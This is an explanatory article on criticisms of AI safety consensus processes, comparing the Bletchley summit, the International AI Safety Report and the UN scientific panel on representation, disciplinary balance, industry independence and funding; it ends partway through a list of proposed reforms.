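# Critiques of AI safety consensus processes from AI ethics scholars and Global South researchers

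## The summits and expert reports that drew the criticism

In an AI safety consensus process, a chosen group of experts writes a joint statement of what researchers know about the risks of artificial intelligence, what they dispute, and what they think is most urgent. Governments have set up two large ones. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report, which appeared in an interim edition in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026.

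The critics fall roughly into three groups. AI ethics scholars study discrimination, labour, surveillance and power in AI systems, often using methods from social science, law or philosophy. Trade unions and human rights groups speak for people whom employers, lenders and police already use software to judge. Research centres in the Global South (loosely, Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and much of Asia and Oceania) work in countries that mostly buy their AI from abroad.

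The critics make several overlapping complaints. Some object to who takes part. Some think the experts are too close to Western institutions and to AI companies. Others object to the priorities. They call severe harms such as a loss of human control over AI "speculative", because the case for them rests more on conjecture than on observation, and they think attention to these harms crowds out attention to present ones, such as a wrongful refusal of credit or welfare. A critic can hold one of these objections without the others. For example, a union official can want to take part without caring much how the other participants define safety, and a researcher in Nairobi can worry about AI-assisted bioweapons as much as anyone in London but still object if nobody has tested the safeguards in Swahili.

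### The Bletchley summit

The British government limited its summit to "frontier AI". *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It singled out the danger of misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and the danger of losing control over advanced systems that do not act on human values and intentions.

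Misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were not on the main agenda. The officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise these risks, and that other bodies were already handling them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 through its Hiroshima process. That is a fair argument for dividing the work, provided the other bodies get comparable attention. But a prime minister who invites world leaders to discuss one set of risks also ranks it above the others, even if the briefing paper describes the efforts as complementary.

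In the same document, the officials defined AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. By that definition, an unfair loan refusal is a safety problem. The host's definition therefore already covered the critics' concerns, but the host chose a narrower subject for the meeting.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They called fairness, accountability, privacy and bias mitigation critically important, but committed themselves to an agenda on frontier AI. The *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that many wanted to tackle present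 and future risks together.

Participants discussed present harms at the summit, but its decisions focused less on them. Governments and companies agreed on tests of new frontier models before release, the UK launched an AI Safety Institute, and the countries present backed a scientific report on frontier AI. The institute's remit did include social harms such as bias, and the UK and its partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI work across Africa.

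### The open letter of 30 October 2023

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Three British bodies coordinated it: the TUC, the country's trade union federation; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. Amnesty International, Privacy International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute all signed. Individual academics also signed, including Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. None of the signatories highlighted in the organisers' announcements was a research centre in the Global South.

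The short letter contains all three objections. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most. They called it a closed-door event about systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They also thought it focused too much on remote existential risks, when people were already losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, facing unfair loan decisions because of their postcode, and being subjected to biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

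The three coordinators emphasized different problems. Adam Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, criticized the hold of "narrow interests" over AI policy. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that working people were excluded from the discussions. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group objected to the agenda, saying that while ministers talked about apocalyptic risks, British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

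The letter's signatories argued that dealing with today's problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Sunak had based his case on severity in a speech four days earlier, saying that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over right now, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it came about. The two sides disagreed about what a government should do first and whom it should ask, but neither called the other's risks imaginary.

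Others disliked the talk of extinction for a different reason. BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, collected over 1,300 signatures, including that of the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, for a letter that called AI a force for good and not an existential threat. The letter predicted that AI would enhance every area of life, provided that its makers shared professional and technical standards. This position differs greatly from the TUC's, although a newspaper could easily group both letters together as criticism of "AI doom".

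The complaints can be compared with the guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which includes 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations. Companies and industry bodies were therefore a minority even of the non-governmental guests. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

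Two of the letter's signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, were on the guest list, as was the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias in AI. This is consistent with the letter, in which the signatories called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited". They were right about unions, since none were on the list. The list does not show who dominated, because it does not record who spoke or who shaped the agenda beforehand.

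### How experts make the International AI Safety Report

All of this came before the International AI Safety Report. The UK government announced the report on the last day of the summit, three days after the letter, in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio was to chair it, and the writers were to summarise existing research on frontier AI without doing new research or making policy recommendations. The report's title changed twice before reaching its present form.

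The procedure matters a good deal for the later arguments, because different people have very different powers in it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lays down the original rules, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the order of review in the latest edition. Taken together, they give these steps:

1. The chair settles the scope, with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel, and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the panel.
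2. The writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists read the early drafts.
3. A combined draft goes to the panel, to the senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society organisations.
4. The writers and the chair consider the comments and adopt those they judge appropriate.
5. Under the 2024 rules, the panel then sees a near-final version. The chair tries to bring its members to agreement and decides the matter if that fails. A member who still disagrees can have the objection printed.

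A secretariat handles recruitment, organizes meetings and collates comments. Its staff come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute in 2023) and from Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec to which Bengio belongs. The arrangement began as a temporary one, and when the first full edition came out, the UK government (2025) explained that it had agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a long-term international host.

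The documents are a little unclear about who has the final say over the report's content. The 2024 rules give the chair final authority, down to the wording, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that the writers collectively had full discretion under the chair's leadership. The difference may never have mattered in practice. More importantly, under both versions no government, company or adviser can veto a sentence.

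Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers. That approval is slow and political, but it makes it harder for a government to disown the text later. Bengio's writers don't need such approval, so the countries that nominate panel members have little control over what the report says.

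The expert totals don't show this division of powers because they combine the people who write with the people who comment. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) counted 75 contributing experts for the interim edition. The total rose to 96 in 2025 and to more than 100 in 2026. In 2025, 33 of the 96 sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, and in 2026 the writing team had just over 30 members.

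The summit and the report therefore need to be judged separately. The summit was a political meeting with a guest list and a host who set the agenda. The report is a scientific text with named authors, and the fair questions about it are who wrote it, what evidence they used and how they treated objections. Some criticisms apply to both. No trade union appears on the Bletchley list or among the civil society reviewers of either full edition of the report. Other criticisms of the summit apply less easily to the report. Companies sat with governments at Bletchley, whereas Bengio kept them out of the interim edition and later admitted them as reviewers. The complaint about remote risks must be checked separately against each edition, because the writers have changed the scope between them.

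### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations selects its panel differently. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Candidates answer an open call and disclose their conflicts of interest, the Secretary-General recommends 40 of them, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

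The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and do the drafting themselves, while the International AI Safety Report is written by people its chair picks, with comments from government nominees. The UN panel presents an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, and its co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year. Bengio's team presents the Safety Report at the international AI summits, which have a new host each time.

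The UN panel's remit is also wider, covering AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, but not military uses. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the preliminary report of July 2026 has seven domains, and its subjects include human rights, the economy and child safety. On paper, this gives the Bletchley critics much of what they asked for.

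The two processes are less separate than their rules suggest, however, because Bengio leads both. The UN resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Bengio has less power at the UN, where the resolution gives the co-chairs no final say over the text. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on working rules and settled for a vague resolution, which contains hardly any.

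One of their disputes was over the panel's independence. The developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating its experts. The Global North opposed any channel that might let governments influence the scientists. The developing countries' bloc took fair representation to mean that states should have more say over who sits on the panel, while the people who signed the October 2023 letter wanted workers and affected communities to take part. As Burke pointed out, some of those people's complaints are about what their own governments do with AI.

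## Who counts as represented on an expert panel

The developing countries that asked for a larger part in choosing the UN panel were thinking of representation by nationality. Two other kinds of representation matter at least as much. Members can represent a place because they work there and see how people use AI, and they can represent a field of study, which affects the kinds of harm they know how to look for. Members who provide one kind of representation often don't provide the others. A Nigerian computer scientist at a Canadian university adds Nigeria to a list of nationalities, but may know less about how banks in Lagos score borrowers than a Dutch anthropologist who has worked there for ten years.

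Whichever meaning they prefer, the critics tend to argue that a panel's members influence what it finds. Because AI safety panels draw their members from a few places and a few fields, the critics consider their findings incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. An estimate of how much a chatbot helps a would-be bioterrorist is no less accurate because everyone who worked on it lives in Boston, but the critics worry about what those people didn't think to estimate.

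Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre of Governance and Human Rights, made an early version of this argument in the week of the Bletchley summit, which Sunak expected to set up a "truly global" panel of experts. Lehuedé objected that the government had invited only a few countries and had picked two themes, misuse and loss of control, that were not relevant to countries where AI was already doing damage. He had talked to residents of Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, who were fighting a Google data centre that would use 169 litres of water per second during a severe drought. He also belonged to an AI research group spanning three Chilean universities, in which almost half the members worked on environmental questions and none worked on the risk of robots going rogue.

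That is some evidence that researchers in different places choose different problems, but it is weak because it comes from a single state-funded group. The rest of his case is more mixed. Chile was one of the countries that Britain invited, and both the interim report and the January 2025 edition had a section on environmental risks, even though none of their writers worked at a Chilean institution. Writers can cover a problem far from where they live if someone has published research on it.

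### Counting by nationality and by place of work

Any count of panel members from the Global South depends on which countries the term includes. One definition covers Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East apart from Israel, and Asia apart from Japan and South Korea, plus Türkiye. This includes China and Singapore, which have far more AI expertise than Malawi, so a second count without them is also useful.

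On the broad definition, 14 of the 30 countries that nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel for Bengio's interim report were in the Global South, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. According to a July 2025 list of the panel's members, the 30 are the nations that Britain invited to its summit, so no general rule produced this balance. Only three of the 30 are African, and two of those, Kenya and Nigeria, nominated officials from their ministries, who may be poorly placed to speak for people with complaints against the state.

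The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues has 29 nominating countries, again with 14 from the Global South. The missing country is the United States, which still had a nominee from its Department of Commerce the previous July. Nine of the report's writers nevertheless work at American universities. Nigeria, by contrast, has a nominee on the panel, but none of the writers work at a Nigerian institution or any other African one.

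The 2026 report names 33 writers besides the chair. About 30 work for organisations in Europe or North America, and two are independent. The other, Kwan Yee Ng, works for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation concerned with AI safety. In 2024, two of the 16 writers worked outside Europe and North America, Ng and Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The team has since doubled and become slightly more Western. These figures are based only on where people work, so an Indian researcher at Princeton counts as American.

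The UN has the reverse problem, because it identifies its members by nationality. In the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 21 of the 40 come from the Global South. Six of those 21 work at universities in Europe or North America:

- Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, at Princeton
- Hoda Heidari of Iran, at Carnegie Mellon
- Rita Orji of Nigeria, at Dalhousie in Canada
- Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt, at ETH Zürich
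- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, at Washington University in St. Louis
- Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, at the University of Luxembourg

The Global South has at most 15 members when they are counted by workplace. Africa's count falls the most, since four of its eight members are on that list. Some members are hard to classify. Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Ressa co-founded a news organisation in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia works for Microsoft in Kenya.

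Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, goes further and claims that more than two thirds of members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. The UN lists 19 of the 40 members as Northern nationals, so at least eight of the other 21 would need a second, Northern nationality. The UN publishes only one nationality for each member, so its list can't confirm this. The essay's claim that most members work for Northern institutions or multinational companies is better supported, since the 19 Northerners and the six academics already make up 25 of the 40.

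The UN says it received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, so it could probably have found more people who work in the South if it had made that a criterion. Others thought its rules already put too much weight on geography. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned that the limit of two members per nationality or employer might exclude world-class experts.

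A member's nationality is also a poor guide to whether their government supports the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, but two Americans sit on the panel.

All this suggests that the panels are too Western, but most of the steering committee for the second Singapore Consensus works at Asian organisations. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome of a meeting that the government of Singapore held in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Of the 14 people on the committee, five work at Chinese organisations, three at Singaporean ones and six at North American ones. Nobody on it is from an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Europe, although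 the wider list of over 100 contributors, from 13 countries, includes people from India.

| Group | Size | Global South | Without China, Singapore and Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2024, nominating countries | 30 | 14 | 11 |
| Safety Report 2026, nominating countries | 29 | 14 | 11 |
| Safety Report 2024, writers by workplace | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety Report 2025, writers by workplace | 29 | 2 | 0 |
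| Safety Report 2026, writers by workplace | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety Report 2026, senior advisers by workplace | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| UN panel, members by nationality | 40 | 21 | 17 |
| UN panel, members by workplace | 40 | 15 | 11 |
| Singapore Consensus 2026, steering committee by workplace | 14 | 8 | 0 |

The Global South has a majority on the Singapore committee under the broad definition and no members under the narrower one, so "Western" is the wrong word for the committee. Most of its members, like most of the Safety Report's writers, come from a few countries with a lot of AI research. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, made this point more sharply at a meeting in Delhi. He described the "global north" of AI as two countries and a few companies, which would put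 most of Europe in the South.

### Counting by discipline

Many AI ethics scholars care less about where the experts live than about what they study. A few months before Bletchley, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued in the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical research agenda for AI safety could not answer the critical questions. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which treats an AI system as a combination of software, people, organisations and rules. On this view, the danger of a medical chatbot depends partly on whether a nurse checks its advice and whether the hospital gives her time to do so. Lazar and Nelson made their argument about the potential dangers of advanced AI as well as the current ones.

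Two weeks after the summit, Lazar helped to organise a meeting between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). In February 2025, a week after the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published a sociotechnical critique of it, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The paper compares the report with the lessons of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in software-controlled systems, and draws heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field.

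Leveson's central point is that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, procedures and surroundings. Reliability, by contrast, can belong to a single component. The two can come apart in either direction:

- A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm, if the people using it want to persecute a minority.
- A weather model can make mistakes without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

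Dobbe thinks the 2025 report confuses model safety with system safety. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models plus parts such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user. The report's remedies are mainly technical attempts to make a model's outputs more reliable, and it concludes that no existing method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. This doesn't surprise Dobbe, who argues that nobody can state what safety requires of a model without knowing what people will use it for, so "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. He would often prefer simpler systems in safety-critical settings. He credits the report with recognising the need for system safety, but notes that the executive summary omits it.

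He attributes the technical slant to the software engineers and computer scientists who dominate AI development and use the concepts of their own disciplines, which is relevant to the first premise of the critics' argument. This explanation is plausible, and the facial recognition example should trouble anyone who equates safety with accuracy. But what the approach recommends is less clear when someone uses a general-purpose model to help design a pathogen. The "system" then includes anyone with a laptop, and a safeguard inside the model may be one of the few ways to intervene.

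In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and narrowed these to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to remove irrelevant results. They then labelled each paper and author by the mix of keywords, and drew a network linking co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

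In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the effect comes from a few prolific people who connect researchers across the whole network. A better measure of the gap between the camps is the share of safety–ethics pairs that could reach each other within five steps. This was 16.9 per cent, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels, a real but not enormous difference. Just over half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields.

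Co-authorship is also an imperfect measure of influence, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, because people read and cite researchers they never write with. Roytburg and Miller overstate the consequences when they cite the January 2025 Safety Report as largely neglecting bias and fairness, since it has a section on bias. Still, based on these figures, a chair who recruits mainly through colleagues would tend to find people from one field.

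The UN panel's members have a somewhat wider range of backgrounds. They include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the journalist Ressa, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online. Most of the others are computer scientists or engineers, and none of the 40 biographies mentions a trade union.

### Critics inside the process

Bengio's defenders can point out that he recruited several of the critics. Deborah Raji, known for her work on auditing AI systems, and Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in the Global South, wrote for both the interim report and the January 2025 edition. Nelson has been a senior adviser to all three editions, as have Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Vidushi Marda, who was at REAL ML in 2024 and is now at AI Collaborative. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. Shalaleh Rismani, one of that edition's four core writers,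 had earlier written a paper with him on finding hazards in AI systems.

Okolo helped write the 2025 edition. Two weeks after it appeared, in *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), she criticised a "distinctly Western" way of thinking about AI safety that often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of pressing harms to marginalised people. She was criticising the field and the summits, and didn't mention the report. Neither she nor Raji is among the writers of the 2026 edition.

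The writers can reject an adviser's comments, but early advice can still matter a great deal. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio credited the Expert Advisory Panel with initially shaping its scope, which determines what subjects the writers cover.

Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy and environmental harm as subjects. Nelson, Narayanan and Marda were all senior advisers at the time. They may have objected and lost, or they may have accepted Bengio's reasoning that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns. The contributor list doesn't show which. Bengio also added reviewers from two Global South organisations that had not reviewed the 2025 edition, the African Centre for Technology Studies and India's Digital Futures Lab, but the number of writers working in the Global South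 fell.

A better test of whether membership shapes findings would be to give the same question to two differently composed panels. The closest example so far is the UN panel's first report. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel's members argued that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is very close to the "evidence dilemma" described in the 2026 Safety Report. The two groups have quite different mixes of nationalities but agreed on a central point, which counts against the idea that membership determines everything. However, Bengio leads both groups, which weakens the test.

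### Seats without research capacity

Some people from the Global South think the argument about seats misses the main problem. Envoy's essay recalls senior officials from developing countries holding decision-making seats at the International Atomic Energy Agency, while many of their countries lacked the scientists and institutions to make use of them. The essay sees the same pattern in the UN's AI panel, where countries gain representation through talented people who have moved abroad, while universities at home gain little. China's delegate made a related point when the General Assembly appointed the panel, urging it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations.

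This objection applies especially to the International AI Safety Report, because its writers summarise existing research. If nobody has tested a model in a given language, even a writer who speaks it has nothing to cite. Okolo puts African researchers' share of publications at AI conferences below 0.05 per cent, and adding another African to the writing team would not change that. A seat on the team still helps, because somebody has to notice that the evidence is missing and make sure the report says so, and a person who works in Nairobi is more likely to do that.

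Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026 to try to produce some of the missing evidence. They were Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, told the launch meeting that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon. She argued that civil society groups can partly fill the gap, because they work close to where people use AI systems and can spot risks that laboratory tests miss.

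Digital Watch reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that translates word by word could miss that she may need urgent care. Someone who speaks the language has to write the test for this error.

The network planned five projects for its first year:

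- benchmarks for how well models perform in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- work to help governments set conditions when they buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- tests of whether language models are useful to doctors and other health workers

Africa alone has over 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a project that builds language technology for the continent, works on about 50 of them. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, also warned that several AI safety networks were starting up at once, including in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. India nominated him to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and he is also a member of the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil also sits on the UN panel and is a senior adviser to the Safety Report. As long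 as organisers keep choosing the same few people, expertise will grow more slowly than the number of seats.

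## Independence from AI companies and the recording of disagreement

A panel can have members from every continent and still depend on the companies whose products it assesses. Here, an expert is independent of a company if the company can't steer what the expert writes through pay, funding, career prospects or control of information. A company can influence a joint report in at least five ways. Its employees can sit on the panel, and it can review the drafts, help pay for the work, supply the evidence, and shape the community from which organisers pick their experts. The evidence for each is quite different, and a rule that blocks one may not block the others, but critics often treat them as a single problem.

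### Employees on the panel and reviewers of the drafts

Bengio explained in his note on the interim report that he had intentionally excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. However, governments chose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group. In the same note, Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition, since they were driving most of the advances and doing some of the research on risk.

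Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft later reviewed both full editions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 company reviewers, including OpenAI, and 30 from civil society. The 18 also include smaller companies, such as Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya. The distinction between the two lists is not always clear, since NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, appears under civil society.

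Reviewers can't insist on a change, because Bengio's team adopts only the comments it judges appropriate. But the team publishes the reviewers' names and not their comments, so an outsider can't tell whether a company corrected a date or got a paragraph softened. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and Bengio's team could do the same without changing anyone's powers.

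Companies have a stronger position on the UN panel, whose members write the report themselves. According to the United Nations, five of the 40 members work for large companies that develop AI: Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) and Andrei Neznamov (the Russian bank Sberbank). A few others have founded smaller AI firms. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

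According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), all 40 panel members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Five people out of 40 can't determine a report's content on their own, but they could have considerable influence in a small working group, and the membership list doesn't show who drafted which chapter.

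### Who pays

The UK government and Mila staff the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, and neither the interim edition nor the 2026 one names a company as a funder. The UN General Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to support the UN panel through voluntary contributions, provided that the contributions are public. The panel's secretariat thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that grew out of the eBay fortune.

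The Omidyar name is linked to an AI company through Omidyar Network (2024), which announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It spent $1.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, and together with two other foundations it took less than 1 per cent of an $884 million sale. It is unclear whether Omidyar Network still owns the shares, or whether the fund that supports the panel ever did. This is weak evidence of influence, but a donor could easily clarify who owns the shares.

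Nafeez Ahmed made a more serious allegation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026). According to the headline and subheading, the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The quoted word alone doesn't establish what the UN conceded or whose interests it meant. Ties to donors who financed AI companies are also less direct than payment by the companies themselves.

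### Whose evidence the experts use

A report can rely on AI companies' research even when the companies have no part in writing it. In the interim report, an asterisk marks any reference published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. At least 43 of the first 127 references, about a third, have one. Most of those 127 support the chapters on how models work and what they can do, where company papers are hard to avoid, so the share for the whole edition may well be lower.

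The asterisks are only a rough guide. Five of the 43 are announcements of business deals, such as Amazon's with Anthropic, which nobody would cite as evidence that a model is safe. Peer-reviewed papers, however, go unmarked even if a company's researchers wrote them, so OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 has an asterisk but its conference paper on GPT-3 doesn't. Still, the UN panel offers less. The last part of its reference list doesn't distinguish Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign or DeepSeek's technical reports from university papers.

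The main argument for using such sources is that companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Two of the developments that Bengio and colleagues highlight at the start of the 2026 edition came largely from companies. Several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies also reported that malicious actors, some of them linked to states, were using AI tools in cyber operations. Without this material, writers would know less about misuse. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that consensus bodies draw on private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest.

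That argument is sound but incomplete, because a company still chooses which tests to run and which results to release. Independent testers could check some of those results, but the UN panel's members describe the institutions that would do this as "embryonic". For now, the writers often have to choose between a company's evidence and no evidence.

### The community that supplies the experts

Influence is hardest to trace when it works through people an organiser already knows. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the field's web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism,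 a movement that seeks to do the most good, longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and the study of threats to human survival.

In their account, the parts of this community reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, then take a job at a company that builds language models while reading safety papers by other members of the community. Donors contributed large sums, most visibly the FTX exchange's Future Fund in 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed. Members now work in industry, universities and policy organisations, so governments hear their ideas from several sources.

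Ahmed and colleagues described a culture without measuring its effect on anyone's conclusions. They also chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than those communities. Most fields have career ladders and prizes. Their account does partly fit the Safety Report. At least eight of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition work at organisations that specialise in advanced AI or extreme risks, such as Forethought, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. But another writer, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, is a well-known sceptic of catastrophic predictions.

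Ties to this community are also different from ties to AI companies, since some of its members work for those companies and others want governments to restrain them. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) makes a more direct charge, that AI providers have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia. If that is right, a ban on company employees would miss most of the problem. People also change jobs, as Pascale Fung did when she took a role at Meta after serving as a senior adviser on the interim report. There is nothing improper in that, but a declaration of interests made on her first day as an adviser would not have included it.

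Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks a shared outlook has affected even the UN panel's definition of AI. He compares four official definitions:

- In 2019 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy.
- In 2023 the OECD dropped both phrases and wrote of "explicit or implicit objectives".
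- In 2024 the European Union put the reference to design back.
- In 2026 the UN panel's members described systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or designers.

Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who are responsible for a system. He traces it to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks gives companies free advertising. The wording did change, but his explanation is weaker, because the OECD removed "human-defined" almost two years before the General Assembly created the panel. Salvaggio also credits the panel for attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions later in the same report, though a regulator who read only the definition might miss that.

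### The Umeå critique and rules on conflicts of interest

The most thorough criticism of the UN panel's independence came a week after its report, from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel asks for trust without giving the public the means to check whether that trust is deserved. They say they have no evidence of capture.

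Members' declarations of interests are not public. The panel names its donors but doesn't give amounts or conditions, or separate money from help in kind. Its members warn that developers conduct many safety assessments themselves, yet the members rely on evidence from developers or groups close to them, including an estimate of how quickly the tasks that AI agents can complete are getting longer. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models, which is close to developers only in a loose sense. The members also don't explain how they ranked their topics, so readers can't tell whether the ranking reflects considered judgement or the interests of prominent members. Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that a body worried about concentrated power takes its money from three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

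They propose five remedies. The panel itself could carry out the first three, and the last two depend on the UN secretariat and member states:

1. Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, including the threshold for consensus.
2. Publish summaries of meetings, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and replies to outside experts.
3. Set out competing scientific views where members disagree, and state how confident the panel is in each finding.
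4. Publish every member's interests and the details of all funding, and create a standing committee that can make members step aside.
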